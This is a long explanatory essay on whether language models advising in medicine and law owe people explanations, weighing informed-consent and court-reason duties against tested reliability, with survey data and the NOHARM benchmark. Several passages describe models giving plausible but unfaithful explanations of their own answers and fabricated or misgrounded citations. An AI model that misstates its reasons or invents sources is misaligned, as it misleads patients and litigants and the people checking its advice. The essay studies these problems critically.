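# Transparency and human autonomy when language models advise in medicine and law

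## What advice in medicine and law owes a person, and what a model's explanation is

A large language model (a "model" from here on) is a computer system that developers first train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then train to answer questions and follow instructions. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Patients, doctors, lawyers, judges and people without a lawyer now ask these models for advice, and the answers usually come with reasons. Ethicists, engineers and lawyers disagree about what those reasons are worth and whether they help people make their own choices.

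In two invented cases, a model gives clear, confident advice to a person who cannot easily tell whether it is right. A woman with diabetes is thirty-six weeks pregnant and sees her obstetrician on Thursday. She asks a model whether to plan a vaginal birth or a caesarean. The model advises her to ask for a caesarean, because diabetes makes a large baby more likely and a large baby's shoulders can stick during delivery. In the other case, a tenant is suing a former landlord over a deposit and has been offered half the money. The offer lapses on Friday, and he asks a model whether to take it. The model advises him to refuse because the landlord missed a legal deadline, and it cites a case on the point.

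### How many people ask

About half of US adults now use AI chatbots, up from a third in 2024, according to Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026). The health-policy organisation KFF (2026) polled 2,480 US adults in May and found that 29% use AI tools for health information or advice at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024. Most people who use chatbots for health want a quick answer, but KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) also found that about one user in five gives trouble affording or getting care as a major reason. Among monthly users, 69% feel confident that they can tell true from false health information from a chatbot, compared with 51% of everyone else, though the poll did not test whether they can.

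There is less data on law. *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs*, published by the British law-reform charity JUSTICE, working with the Administrative Fairness Lab, reports a survey of 3,287 people in the winter of 2025–26. Of the 1,428 who had been in a legal dispute in the previous two years, 16.3% had used a chatbot for help with it. Some asked about tenancy deposits. Only 6% of these users relied on the chatbot alone, but chatbot users were less likely than other people with disputes to have gone to a solicitor (33.9% against 44.6%).

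The professionals use these tools too. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72% of doctors had at least one use for AI in their own practice. The survey's headline figure of 81% includes doctors who are unsure what their practice offers. Both figures cover more kinds of AI than language models. The most common use is summaries of research and standards of care (39%), while 17% of doctors use AI to assist diagnosis.

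Estimates of AI use among lawyers depend heavily on who answers the survey. State Bar of Texas' *Texas attorneys AI use more than doubled since 2024* (2026) puts use at 62%, up from 30% two years earlier. Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) bases its 83% figure on just over 700 respondents. Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026) reports that 70% of law-firm attorneys use AI at least weekly. For judges, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) contacted a random sample of 502 US federal judges for *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, and 112 replied. Just over 60% of those who replied had used an AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. Judges with strong feelings about AI may have been more or less likely to reply than others.

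So the tenant might hire a lawyer and still get advice that began with a model. The pregnant woman's obstetrician may never learn that she asked a model first. In the American Medical Association survey, 30% of doctors think most of their patients use AI, but only 8% say most of their patients mention it.

### What doctors, lawyers and courts already owe

If the woman asks the obstetrician her question, well-developed law governs the conversation. The leading British case, the UK Supreme Court's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), has similar facts. Nadine Montgomery had diabetes and faced a 9–10% risk of shoulder dystocia, in which the baby's shoulders are too wide to pass through the mother's pelvis. Her doctor did not tell her about the risk. According to the court's press summary, the doctor thought a grave outcome for the baby was very unlikely, and expected that women who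 heard about the risk would choose a caesarean, which she considered against their interests. There were complications, and Montgomery's son has serious disabilities.

The lower courts had applied the Bolam test, the usual standard for medical negligence in Britain, by asking whether a responsible body of medical opinion would have accepted the doctor's silence. The Supreme Court rejected that test for deciding what a doctor must tell a patient. The judges reasoned that estimating how likely an operation is to injure someone takes medical expertise, but that such expertise can't settle whether to run the risk, because that depends partly on what the patient cares about. A doctor must therefore take reasonable care to make the patient aware of any material risk in a recommended treatment, and of any reasonable alternative. A risk is material if it would probably matter to a reasonable person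 in the patient's place, or if the doctor knows, or should know, that it would matter to this particular patient.

The court took the important second half of that test from an Australian case, *Rogers v Whitaker*, in which a patient who was already blind in one eye faced a risk of blindness in the other. A percentage could not convey what that risk meant to her. The court therefore insisted that doctors discuss risks with patients in terms they can follow. Giving a patient a mass of technical detail and collecting a signature is not enough. Under the professional guidance that the court quoted, a doctor may recommend an option but must not pressure the patient to accept it.

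At its core, informed consent requires a competent person to agree voluntarily, understanding the options, the risks and the alternatives. There are exceptions for emergencies and for information that would seriously damage the patient's health. Critics object that some patients would rather trust their doctor than hear everything that might go wrong, and that consultations are short. The UK Supreme Court listed these objections and replied that patients may decline to be told, and that a legal duty makes even hurried doctors stop and talk.

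Lawyers owe something similar. Since 1983, the American Bar Association's model rules have required a lawyer to explain a matter well enough for the client to make informed decisions, and Washington State Bar News' *RPC 1.4* (2024) describes informing and explaining as still the heart of the rule. The D.C. Bar's version requires a lawyer to pass on a settlement offer promptly. The official comment says a client should know enough to "participate intelligently" in decisions about the aims of the case and how to pursue them. New Hampshire Judicial Branch's *Rule 1.4. Client Communications* goes further and covers the practical aspects of a matter and alternative courses of action. Under that standard, the tenant's lawyer would have to discuss the missed deadline as well as how long the case will take, what it will cost, and whether the landlord will ever pay. In practice, explanations fall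 short. One person in the JUSTICE survey pasted in an email from their own lawyer and asked the chatbot to put it in "normal person language".

Courts have a different duty, since judges decide for people rather than advise them. In *English v Emery Reimbold & Strick* (2002), excerpted in the case digest *Judge's Reasons Must Show How Reached*, the Court of Appeal of England and Wales held that the parties must be able to see why one won and the other lost. The judge need not mention every factor, but must identify the matters critical to the decision and explain how they were resolved. The duty is partly practical, because reasons let the losing side consider whether to appeal, as Hill (2026) notes in *Court / Tribunal duty to give adequate reasons for decision (Collatory Case)*. Reasons support contestability, a person's practical ability to challenge a decision and have someone reconsider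 it.

This duty applies even when the answer is right. Deka Chambers' *The Dekagram* (2025) describes a judge who made a sensible case-management order after a short hearing and told the parties they could gather some of the reasoning from the discussion. The Court of Appeal let the order stand but found that the judge had erred by not explaining it.

### What it takes for a choice to be one's own

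These duties rest on the idea of autonomy, a person's capacity to decide by their own values. In the standard account in medical ethics, from Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, a choice is autonomous when the person acts intentionally, understands what they are doing, and is not controlled by anyone else's influence. The first condition is usually easy to meet. The other two come in degrees, so the practical question is whether someone understands enough, and is free enough of controlling influence, for the decision to count as theirs.

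*Montgomery* fits this closely. Its requirement that information be comprehensible helps the patient understand, and the guidance against pressure helps keep the patient free from control. A doctor who withholds a fact to steer the patient, as Montgomery's did, undermines both.

Some philosophers think the account treats people as too solitary. On a relational view of autonomy, people form their values and reach good decisions with the help of others, so a patient who thinks aloud with a midwife or a sister is exercising autonomy. Needing help doesn't count against the two people above on either account. But on the relational view, it also matters what sort of helper a model is and whether the conversation leads the woman towards or away from her obstetrician.

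A model can improve a person's understanding. It can explain shoulder dystocia to a pregnant woman at midnight, in plain words, as many times as she likes. But people can also feel they understand when they do not. Yang and Xu, in *Ethical Governance of Large Language Models in Health Care*, describe a patient who takes a model's account of treatment options as authoritative medical advice, although no clinician has checked it. How serious this concern is depends on what the model's explanation is.

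### How a model writes an answer, and then its reasons

Software first splits the woman's message into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a list of numbers. The numbers then pass through the many layers of a network. In the Transformer, the design behind today's leading models, each layer updates a token's numbers with a weighted mixture of information from other tokens, so the numbers for "caesarean" come to depend partly on "diabetes" and "thirty-six weeks". The network then produces a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

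Training makes some continuations more probable than others. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) describes how a model first learns to predict words across a huge body of text, and developers then refine it with human feedback on what a good answer looks like. The people who give that feedback can see whether an explanation reads well, but not the computation that produced it. So this kind of training tends to favour reasons that people like, whether or not those reasons had anything to do with the answer.

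Many models also write a chain of thought, which is step-by-step text that comes before the answer or alongside it. The model produces this text the same way it produces the answer, one token at a time. When the chain of thought comes first, it can affect the answer, because every later token depends on the text so far. But it may leave out things that affected the answer, and some of it may have had no effect.

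Without a search, a model can generate a case name just as it generates any other phrase, so a name that looks right may belong to no case (a fabricated citation). With retrieval, software fetches documents and places them in the model's input for the model to use and cite. The tenant's case is then much more likely to exist, but it may still fail to support the claim about the deadline, which would make it a misgrounded citation.

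If the woman then types "Why do you say that?", the model continues the text with whatever its training makes probable after such a question. Numbers left over from computing the first answer feed into the second, but no step compares the new sentences with the earlier computation or corrects them if they misdescribe it. Atakishiyev and colleagues make a similar point about chains of thought, which people often use to find out how a model reached its answer. They note that it remains unclear whether the stated reasoning matches the output.

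### Three things people call an explanation

Much of the disagreement about transparency comes from using the word for three different things. For example, the model's short answer told the woman to ask for a caesarean because diabetes raises the risk that her baby's shoulders will get stuck during birth.

A process account is an explanation of what caused the model to give this answer. The cause may have been the word "diabetes", or it may have been her remark that she was dreading labour, in which case the same model would have recommended a vaginal birth without it. Finding out requires investigating the model, either by changing the input and seeing how the answer changes or by examining the network's internal workings.

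A justification gives reasons for believing the answer, regardless of what caused the model to give it. The 9–10% figure from *Montgomery* is part of a justification, and so is a comparison with the risks of surgery, which the model's short answer leaves out. The patient's obstetrician can check both without knowing anything about the model.

A reliability record shows how often the system is right, for whom and on which tasks. She could use it to see how the model's advice to pregnant women with diabetes compares with that of specialists. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Ethical Considerations in Personal Health Large Language Models*, cite an evaluation of model-written clinical summaries that found invented content (hallucinations) in 1.47% of outputs and clinically significant omissions in 3.45%. They warn that such figures may not carry over to open-ended conversations like hers.

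The older professional duties require different items on this list. A doctor's duty under *Montgomery* is mostly one of justification, which means telling the patient the risks and the alternatives. A judge's reasons must also justify the result, but they must record what was critical to the decision too, which makes them a kind of process account. None of these duties centres on the adviser's success rate, presumably because a licence and the threat of a lawsuit serve as substitutes for it. A chatbot has no licence, and doctors seem aware of the gap. In the American Medical Association survey, 88% rated validation of safety and efficacy by a trusted body, with monitoring over time, as important in helping them adopt AI tools.

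An explanation is faithful if the reasons it states are those that produced the answer, and plausible if a reader finds it convincing. Liu and Liu caution that a model's after-the-fact explanations may be plausible without being faithful. Experimenters can test for the difference, but a patient reading an explanation on a screen can judge only whether it is plausible.

Neither property guarantees good advice. If the woman's dread of labour influenced the model's answer, its explanation about shoulders is unfaithful, but the risk is real and she should certainly raise it on Thursday. The tenant could have the opposite problem. His model may have relied on the case it cites, which would make its explanation faithful, but the case may concern a different kind of tenancy and give him no reason to turn the money down.

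## The view that people are owed reasons

An obstetrician who recommends a caesarean must explain the risks and the alternatives, and a judge who rules against a tenant must say why. Many ethicists think these duties still hold when a model has helped produce the advice or ruling. Some base this view on the patient's consent or values, others on people's need to challenge decisions or on what doctors need to do their work well.

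Most writers who defend this view wrote about software that outputs a diagnosis, a risk score or a ranked list without giving reasons. They call it a black box because nobody can follow in detail how it gets from the input to the output. A language model's inner workings are also very hard to follow, but it will write out reasons when asked. Whether those reasons are useful depends on whether the person needs a process account, a justification or a reliability record, and the arguments for this view differ on which one people need.

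### Consent to a recommendation nobody can explain

The consent argument, as Bjerring and Busch make it in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, has three premises:

1. A patient makes an informed choice only if she can weigh a recommendation against her own goals, and for that she needs to know why her doctor recommends it.
2. A doctor who knows that a system is more accurate and better informed than any specialist should follow it, other things being equal.
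3. If the system is a black box, nobody can say why it prefers one treatment to another, so the doctor can't tell the patient.

It follows that a doctor who does the right thing by the evidence can't give the patient what an informed choice requires.

Bjerring and Busch give the example of a patient called Mary. A network trained on the records of millions of people estimates her risk of an aggressive breast cancer at 92%. In a second version of the case, the network also ranks treatments, and it rates removing both breasts as far more likely to succeed than chemotherapy or hormone treatment. Mary strongly prefers hormone treatment. Her doctor can explain the side effects of all three options, but does not know why the network rated hormone treatment so low. The doctor can tell her that the system is very accurate and has compared her with many similar people, but Bjerring and Busch doubt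 that this is useful to her.

Mary's question is about her cancer, so a justification would answer it. She needs a process account only because, in this example, medicine cannot explain the patterns the network found, so any explanation would have to come from the network's workings. Bjerring and Busch admit that the case is extreme. The woman who is thirty-six weeks pregnant is in a much better position because her obstetrician can explain shoulder dystocia and the risks of surgery from the medical literature, regardless of why the model suggested a caesarean.

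The best reply is that patients already accept treatments and tests whose workings are unknown to their doctors, and sometimes to everyone, as the ethicist Alex London has argued. Da Silva (2023), in *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, gives the examples of lithium and acetaminophen (paracetamol), which doctors prescribed for years without knowing exactly how they work. Many legal systems require doctors to disclose a treatment's risks, benefits and alternatives, but not that its mechanism is unknown. Da Silva thinks doctors should probably tell patients when an AI system is opaque and pass on any odd results from audits. On this view, a patient who knows these things can still consent.

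Bjerring and Busch answer that ordinary medicine is less opaque than this suggests. A family doctor may not understand a new blood test, but some specialist does. Even when nobody knows how a drug works, the doctor can tell the patient who took part in the trials, how researchers ran them and how large the effect was. A network might rely on a mix of facts such as education, coffee consumption, hair colour and holidays in Italy that a doctor could make no sense of.

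This answer weakens the view considerably, because facts about who took part in a trial and how they did belong to a reliability record, and researchers can compile one for an AI system too. A lithium trial shows how people did on lithium, whereas a test of Mary's network might show only how often its recommendations were right across many patients and treatments. She would want to know how women like her did when they followed its advice to have surgery and when they did not. If researchers collected those results, Mary would seem to lack nothing that a patient on lithium has. Gerdes (2024) takes a middle position in *The role of explainability in AI-supported medical decision-making*, combining thorough testing in real clinics with explanations that are incomplete but practical enough for a doctor and patient to use together.

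Law has no real equivalent of lithium. The tenant can't win with an argument that nobody can state, because someone has to put it to the judge. He therefore needs a justification that a court would accept. But his decision about the landlord's offer also depends on a forecast of his chances, and a good reliability record might be enough reason to trust that forecast.

### Whose values rank the treatments

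Even if a doctor could explain everything about how a system ranks treatments, the ranking might still reflect someone else's idea of a good outcome. McDougall (2019) raises this concern in *Computer knows best?*, which examines IBM's Watson for Oncology. Watson ranked cancer treatments for doctors by how long patients survived free of disease, and sorted them into green, amber and red groups.

McDougall argues that the best treatment depends partly on what the patient cares about. Any system that ranks treatments has to trade some outcomes against others, such as a longer life against a more comfortable one. If developers fix that trade-off in advance and nobody mentions it, the patient receives the developers' value judgment as if it were a medical finding. McDougall concludes that such systems risk bringing back paternalism, with a computer making the choices doctors once made for patients,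 and that the patient's own values should drive the ranking.

An example with invented numbers shows how much can depend on this. Treatment A gives a patient six more years of life on average, with constant nausea and fatigue. Treatment B gives four and a half years with few side effects. A system that ranks by survival puts A first. If the patient values a year with A's side effects at *w*, where a year on B counts as 1, then A is worth 6*w* and B is worth 4.5, so A is better only if *w* is above 0.75. A is therefore better for a patient who could live with the nausea and sets *w* at 0.9, which makes A worth 5.4, but B is better for one who would hate it and sets *w* at 0.5, which makes A worth 3.

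Researchers can estimate the six years and the four and a half, but only the patient can supply *w*. Even with *w*, the calculation leaves things out. For example, a man who badly wants to see his granddaughter start school in five years might choose A no matter how sick it made him.

To protect her choice, the patient needs a justification that states the trade-off. She also needs one fact from the process account, which is what the ranking maximises. Watson's designers could have told her this. A language model makes it harder to find out, because nobody set a weight for nausea and any trade-off the model makes came from its training. She can ask the model what it prioritised, but the answer may be no more faithful than its other explanations. She would learn more by telling the model that side effects matter a great deal to her, asking again, and seeing whether the ranking changes.

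One reply is that a ranking is only advice. *Should we be afraid of medical AI?*, written in response to McDougall, distinguishes evidence-based advice from decision-making, and adds that machine learning could make medicine more personal by using much more data. Bjerring and Busch also see little difficulty, because if a system aims only to eradicate the disease and its recommendation conflicts with what the patient wants, she and her doctor can look for another treatment.

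McDougall anticipates this reply and objects that the patient's values then come in only as a reaction to a finished list, when they should have shaped the list. The reply also depends on a doctor being present. Bjerring and Busch acknowledge that there would be deep problems about how to build in a patient's values if patients dealt with such systems directly. Many people now do this. When the pregnant woman's model recommended a caesarean, it put avoiding shoulder dystocia ahead of an easier recovery without asking her which mattered more.

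Da Silva's stronger objection is that respect for a patient's preferences has little to do with explainability. A fully transparent system could ignore those preferences, while an opaque one could collect them first and use them. This seems right, and it fits McDougall's own remedy of designing "value-flexible" systems that adapt to each patient's goals. The values argument is a good reason to ask patients what they want and to disclose what a ranking maximises, but not to insist on a full account of how the model works.

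The tenant needs the same things as the patient. Suppose he has a 70% chance of recovering his whole deposit in court, and going to court would cost him a tenth of it, win or lose. Refusing the offer is then worth 60% of the deposit on average, compared with 50% for accepting. A model that maximises expected money would recommend refusing. But if he needs the cash for next month's rent, he may be wiser to accept, and the model can't allow for that unless he mentions it or is asked about it.

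### Reasons for planning, objecting and appealing

The patient and the tenant don't have to follow a model's advice, but people have much less freedom when a court, a welfare office or a hospital makes a decision about them. *The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) begins its argument for reasons with institutions like these, which hold power over people who can't realistically avoid them.

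The first premise is that such power is legitimate and fair only if people can look after their own interests under it, which Vredenburgh calls informed self-advocacy. They must be able to have a say in the rules, plan their lives around them, and get mistakes corrected. The second premise is that people can't do these things without explanations. The third is that institutions can provide explanations without an excessive burden. Together the premises support a moral right to an explanation, whether or not the law grants one.

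The case of Kyle Behm illustrates the second premise. Behm applied for several low-skilled jobs that he was qualified to do, and every employer turned him down. All the applications included a personality test, and a friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest grade. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father complained to the US agency that handles job discrimination. But his father was a retired lawyer, and Vredenburgh doubts that most people in Behm's position would have known that a red score was something to complain about. To recognise that, they would need to know why the employer thought the test was relevant to the job.

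On Vredenburgh's view, people who want to object to a decision or influence the rules need to know the rule and the main reasons that justify it. People who want to plan need to know the rule and what tends to bring about the result they want, such as the habits that help borrowers repay their loans. They do not usually need the causal history of their own case.

An Australian system for detecting welfare overpayments shows that people can understand why a decision about them is wrong without a record of how the software processed their file. The system assumed that people earned their yearly income evenly across the year. Someone who earned $13,000 in the first six months and nothing afterwards would appear to have earned $500 every fortnight, including the fortnights when they had no work and were entitled to benefits. Once campaigners had publicised this method, people with seasonal jobs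 could see why their debt notices were wrong.

Critics may object that any description of a complicated system will be either inaccurate or too hard for most people to use. Vredenburgh answers that institutions should provide free experts and advocates, much as caseworkers once told welfare claimants which form they had forgotten to sign. These experts could also spot unfair patterns across many cases. Some systems may still be too complex to explain this way. Vredenburgh would rule out such a system if it imposes serious harms on people, or withholds what they are entitled to, without giving them a chance to understand how to comply with its rules.

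Patients have their own reasons for objecting. In *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, Ploug and Holm (2025) list questions that someone might reasonably ask after an AI system has contributed to their diagnosis, such as how good the system is, who built it, whether its makers have a conflict of interest, and why the doctor thinks it is this disease when a neighbour with the same symptoms has a different one. They say such questions arise from uncertainty about the diagnosis, surprise at it, or suspicion that something has gone wrong.

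Tools for explaining AI systems rarely settle these questions. According to Ploug and Holm, most show which features of the input matter when a system makes a given diagnosis, but they seldom show why it rejected the disease the patient expected. A patient who is unsure or surprised needs to hear how accurate the system is and why the doctor followed it. A suspicious patient may need a way to contest the diagnosis, perhaps with a right to a second opinion. Their earlier paper, *Right to Contest AI Diagnostics* (2022), derives 14 information requirements from the patient's right to contest.

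A related argument draws on the idea of public reason in political philosophy, which holds that anyone who exercises power over people's vital interests must justify it with reasons those people could accept. Da Silva describes the philosopher Jocelyn Maclure's version, which answers the objection that human minds are opaque too. Maclure agrees that individuals often can't say why they made a decision. But courts and public bodies make up for this with hearings, written reasons and appeals, and Maclure sees nothing comparable for an AI system that nobody can explain. On this view, the law should require organisations to be able to explain and justify their systems' decisions.

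Da Silva replies that medicine already has such institutions. Before a tool reaches a patient, it may go through clinical trials, ethics boards, a safety regulator and a funding body, and the doctor who uses it must still meet professional standards. Each stage produces reasons for using the tool and a chance to question them, without requiring anyone to know how the tool works inside. If these checks are too weak, governments should strengthen them for drugs and devices as well as for AI. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) go further in *No right to an explanation*, arguing that people usually have no right to an explanation of an algorithmic decision. They reject both the public-reason argument and the idea that people have a right to an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision.

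Da Silva's reply is more convincing for hospitals than for courts. A regulator's reasons show why a hospital may use a tool, and a patient who distrusts the result can usually refuse the treatment or see another doctor. A tenant who has lost in court can only appeal, and to do that he needs to know what decided his own case. Suppose the judge had asked a model to summarise the evidence, and the summary left out a letter in which the landlord admitted missing the deadline. The judgment might be well argued and sincere, but the tenant would still not know what had gone wrong.

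He therefore needs a process account as well as a justification, mainly to explain how the judge used the model. A technical description of the network would not have helped him find the missing letter. He also cannot rely on patterns across many decisions, which Vredenburgh considers a good way to detect discrimination, because he has only one case.

### Reasons a doctor can argue with

The other arguments concern what institutions and professionals owe to patients and litigants. In *Critical Engagement*, Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025) argue that doctors improve their judgment by examining the reasons for a view that differs from their own, as they would with a colleague. They add that a transparent system gives doctors such reasons, while an opaque one does not. Since better judgment tends to help patients, hospitals have a reason to prefer transparent systems.

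In one of their cases, a doctor favours treatment X and the system recommends Y. She checks how it reached that recommendation and finds that the patient's ethnicity played a part. She looks further and learns that people of that ethnicity are more prone to a genetic condition she had overlooked, so she changes her mind. If the system had made a mistake about ethnicity, she could have caught that too.

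In a second case the system is opaque but has a better record than human doctors. If the doctor sticks to X, she knowingly does what is probably worse for her patient. If she switches to Y, she abandons her own judgment without learning what was wrong with it, so she is no wiser the next time. Lim and colleagues think that switching compromises her integrity somewhat. In a third case, a nurse suspects a cardiac arrest but can't say why. A system that points to the patient's breathing pattern confirms the hunch and teaches the nurse what to look for.

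In a similar case from research, an AI system that predicted outcomes for cardiac arrest patients turned out to rely partly on creatinine, a substance measured in blood tests, for patients who had responded well to a form of heart-lung support. Researchers then included creatinine in a new score for deciding who should get that treatment.

This argument requires an accurate account of how the system reached its answer. Lim and colleagues count a system as transparent only if people can understand its workings directly or a second model reproduces them very closely. A language model's explanation of its own answer would not meet this standard just by being well written.

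They restrict their argument to medicine, and they say it does not show that AI must be transparent for its use there to be justified. They also leave open whether hospitals should prefer transparent systems, all things considered. An opaque system may be more accurate, and in an emergency there may be no time to study anyone's reasons.

One objection is that a true account of how a system works may be useless. Lim and colleagues take an example from Muralidharan and colleagues in which a system recommends palliative care over chemotherapy for a man called Hal, largely because he likes badminton. They suggest that badminton may stand for an active way of life, and that his doctor could use the clue to start a conversation about what Hal values. That might work, but the doctor would be guessing what the clue meant. Lim and colleagues also warn that doctors who fill gaps in a system's reasoning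 with their own explanations may deceive themselves and their patients, and Hal's doctor seems to run the same risk.

A more serious objection is that doctors can engage with any good reasons, whether or not those reasons produced the recommendation. Lim and colleagues accept this in principle, but they worry about a model that can defend anything. They compare it to a doctor who hires a brilliant rhetorician to justify all her decisions, and whose patients would be foolish to find the speeches reassuring. They add that when a system has proved accurate, its actual reasoning has a track record that a justification written afterwards lacks. This track record helps in discovering things like the role of creatinine, but it matters less for the obstetrician, who can check a claim about diabetes and large babies against what she already knows.

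For lawyers the advantage is smaller still. Suppose a model has learned that a tenant's judge tends to favour tenants in the morning, and predicts on that basis that the tenant will win. A process account would reveal this, and the tenant's lawyer might use it when deciding whether to settle. But she could hardly mention it in court. There she needs to know whether the case the model cited supports the point about the deadline, and she can find that out by reading the case.

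## The view that tested reliability matters more than explanation

Some advice is harder to check than a claim about diabetes or a cited case, because it comes with reasons that nobody can check or with no reasons. Some ethicists think people may still act on such advice if thorough testing shows that the system is usually right. On this view, a patient like Mary needs the network that ranked her cancer treatments to have a good reliability record, but she doesn't need an account of how it produced the ranking.

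### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

Alex London, who compares opaque AI systems to drugs like lithium, thinks critics expect medicine to work like structural engineering. Engineers can explain why a bridge will stand because they understand loads and materials well. Doctors know far less about the causes of disease, and they often learn that a treatment works long before they learn why.

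London also thinks a persuasive explanation can be dangerous. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer, on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. The theory sounded sensible, but clinical trials showed it was false.

London therefore cares most about how accurate a system is compared with the alternatives. Suppose an opaque system misses 2 cancers in every 100 and an explainable one misses 5. Hospitals that chose the explainable system for 10,000 patients with cancer would miss 300 more cancers. London says a blanket preference for simpler models is "a lethal prejudice" unless some other benefit to patients makes up for such losses.

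Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, reply that accuracy on a test does not guarantee a benefit to patients, because doctors still have to act on the result. Doctors may ignore a system they don't understand, even if it outperforms them. Suppose doctors are right 80% of the time on their own, and are as likely to follow a system in hard cases as in easy ones. If an opaque system is right 95% of the time but doctors follow it in only half their cases, they will be right 87.5% of the time. If an explainable system is right 90% of the time and doctors follow it in 90% of their cases, they will be right 89% of the time. Hatherley and colleagues also cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who doubts that explainable systems have to be less accurate.

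London, who has also called for trials that measure patient outcomes, can accept most of this. A trial in which doctors used each system would show directly which one helped more.

A well-known example seems harder for London to answer. Rich Caruana and colleagues found that a neural network rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than those without it. Asthma patients in the data did die less often, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. But a hospital that used the network to decide who could go home would have put them in danger. The researchers preferred a less accurate model that they could inspect and correct.

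London answers that the network correctly predicted who would die under normal care, and that the mistake would be using it to decide who needs that care. On this view, hospitals should test a system for one specific use and allow it only for that use. This would probably prevent the harm, but someone has to suspect a problem before they can design the right test, and inspecting the model is one way to notice possible problems.

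Patients seem to share London's priorities to some extent. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* describes two citizens' juries in which jurors were less inclined to put explanation ahead of accuracy in healthcare than in other settings. *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease* reports interviews about a tool for ruling out heart disease. Fourteen of 20 patients and 10 of 11 health professionals said they would trust the tool's results only if it had proved valid. Eight of the patients said they would trust it if their doctor did.

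### Trusting a system that nobody can inspect

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) apply the philosophical version of this view, computational reliabilism, to medicine. It holds that people are justified in believing a computer system's results if the system is reliable, meaning it produces trustworthy results most of the time. An oncologist could therefore trust such a system to calculate chemotherapy doses even without being able to follow its calculations.

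The evidence for reliability comes from four sources. Developers compare the system's results with known solutions and experimental data, and they check whether a result reflects the real problem or a quirk of the model. They also review how well earlier attempts to build and run such systems went. Experts in the field judge the system and its results.

Durán and Jongsma doubt that explanation tools can replace evidence from testing. Suppose one program diagnoses skin cancer and a second explains the diagnosis by pointing to the size and colour of a mole. The doctor then needs a reason to believe the second program, which may be just as opaque as the first. If her reason is that researchers have tested it, they could have tested the first program instead. Durán and Jongsma still count transparency as useful extra evidence of reliability.

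*On misconceptions in the ethical assessment of medical AI* (2026), a response in the Journal of Medical Ethics, calls the foundations of Durán and Jongsma's argument technically unsound. It objects that they treat AI and machine learning as a single thing and wrongly assume that an unexplained correlation must be opaque. It adds that they overlook the methods economists, biostatisticians and epidemiologists already use to deal with uncertainty and identify causes.

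The response recommends rigorous validation and openly reported performance, which is close to what defenders of reliability already want, so it weakens their philosophical argument more than their practical advice. But its point about causes is important. The pneumonia network predicted deaths well, yet its predictions would have been a poor guide to whom to treat.

### Explanations that reassure too easily

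Some defenders of testing think explanations can make things worse. Many explanation tools for medical images produce a heat map, which colours the parts of an X-ray that most affected the result. The map doesn't show a doctor how those parts affected the result or whether the result was right. Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues argued in 2021 that explanations of single results like this give false reassurance, and that thorough validation protects patients better.

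*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) describes a study that supports this warning, in which explanation tools produced reassuring explanations for untrained models. But it also cites an experiment by Julian Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists looked for lung lesions on chest X-rays with an AI system's help. Radiologists who also saw heat maps were 4.7 percentage points more accurate than those who did not. The maps made them more likely to follow the system when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong.

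This experiment is good evidence against dismissing explanations altogether. It also fits the reliability view quite well, since researchers had to test doctors with and without the maps to find out that the maps helped.

### When a black box is acceptable

Few people on this side of the debate think accuracy is enough on its own. *When is black-box AI justifiable to use in healthcare?* (Prince and Savulescu, 2026) summarises the pair's 2025 article. They would allow a black box if it is highly accurate and reliable and if other conditions are met, such as patient consent and regulatory oversight. They say hospitals should also weigh how serious and urgent the decision is, whether the system is biased, and how far humans are involved.

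The pregnant woman has until Thursday and can ask a specialist, so she has little urgent reason to rely on an answer she can't check. But she may have no explainable model to use instead. Allen, Wilkinson and Savulescu (2026) note in *When is it safe to introduce an AI system into healthcare?* that an interpretable alternative to a language model may be impossible.

Ethicists remain divided over whether medical AI must be explainable. *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare* (Freyer, Groß and Lipprandt, 2024) reviewed 44 papers that took a position on the question, of which 27 were against a general requirement and 17 were in favour. About a third of the 44 made the answer depend on the context, such as the risks involved or what the patient values.

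The count is weak evidence of who is right, especially as the two sides share some premises. For example, several writers agree that explanations added to a black box are unreliable, but some conclude that hospitals should stop asking for explanations and others that hospitals should use only models simple enough to understand directly. More of the papers appeared in 2022 than in any other year, so most of this debate took place before doctors and patients began using language models widely.

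### Testing a model that answers any question

A program that calculates chemotherapy doses does one job, so researchers can test it on a thousand cases, compare its doses with the correct ones, and expect it to behave the same way next month. The woman's model answers questions about births, leases and dinner, and a good record on one subject isn't much evidence that it is reliable on the others. Its developer may replace it within months, and a small change in how she describes herself may change its advice.

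NOHARM, a benchmark of medical advice, is the most thorough attempt to address some of these problems. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) introduced it, and the 2026 revision covers 20 language models and four clinical tools that use retrieval. The researchers adapted 100 cases across ten specialties from questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. They then listed 4,249 things a model might recommend, from blood tests to follow-up visits.

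Three doctors rated each action from 1 to 9. Good advice should include actions that score 7 or more and leave out those that score 3 or less. Scores from 4 to 6 mean the right choice is uncertain. A model can therefore make an error of omission or commission. An error counts as severe only if all three doctors gave it the most serious rating.

Depending on the system, the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, which are hard for a patient to spot because incomplete advice can look complete. The clinical tools generally did better than the general-purpose models, but every model did better than doing nothing, which scored 37%.

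The researchers stress that these figures are not rates of real injury. Their strict grading software often counted an action as missing when the answer implied it without stating it.

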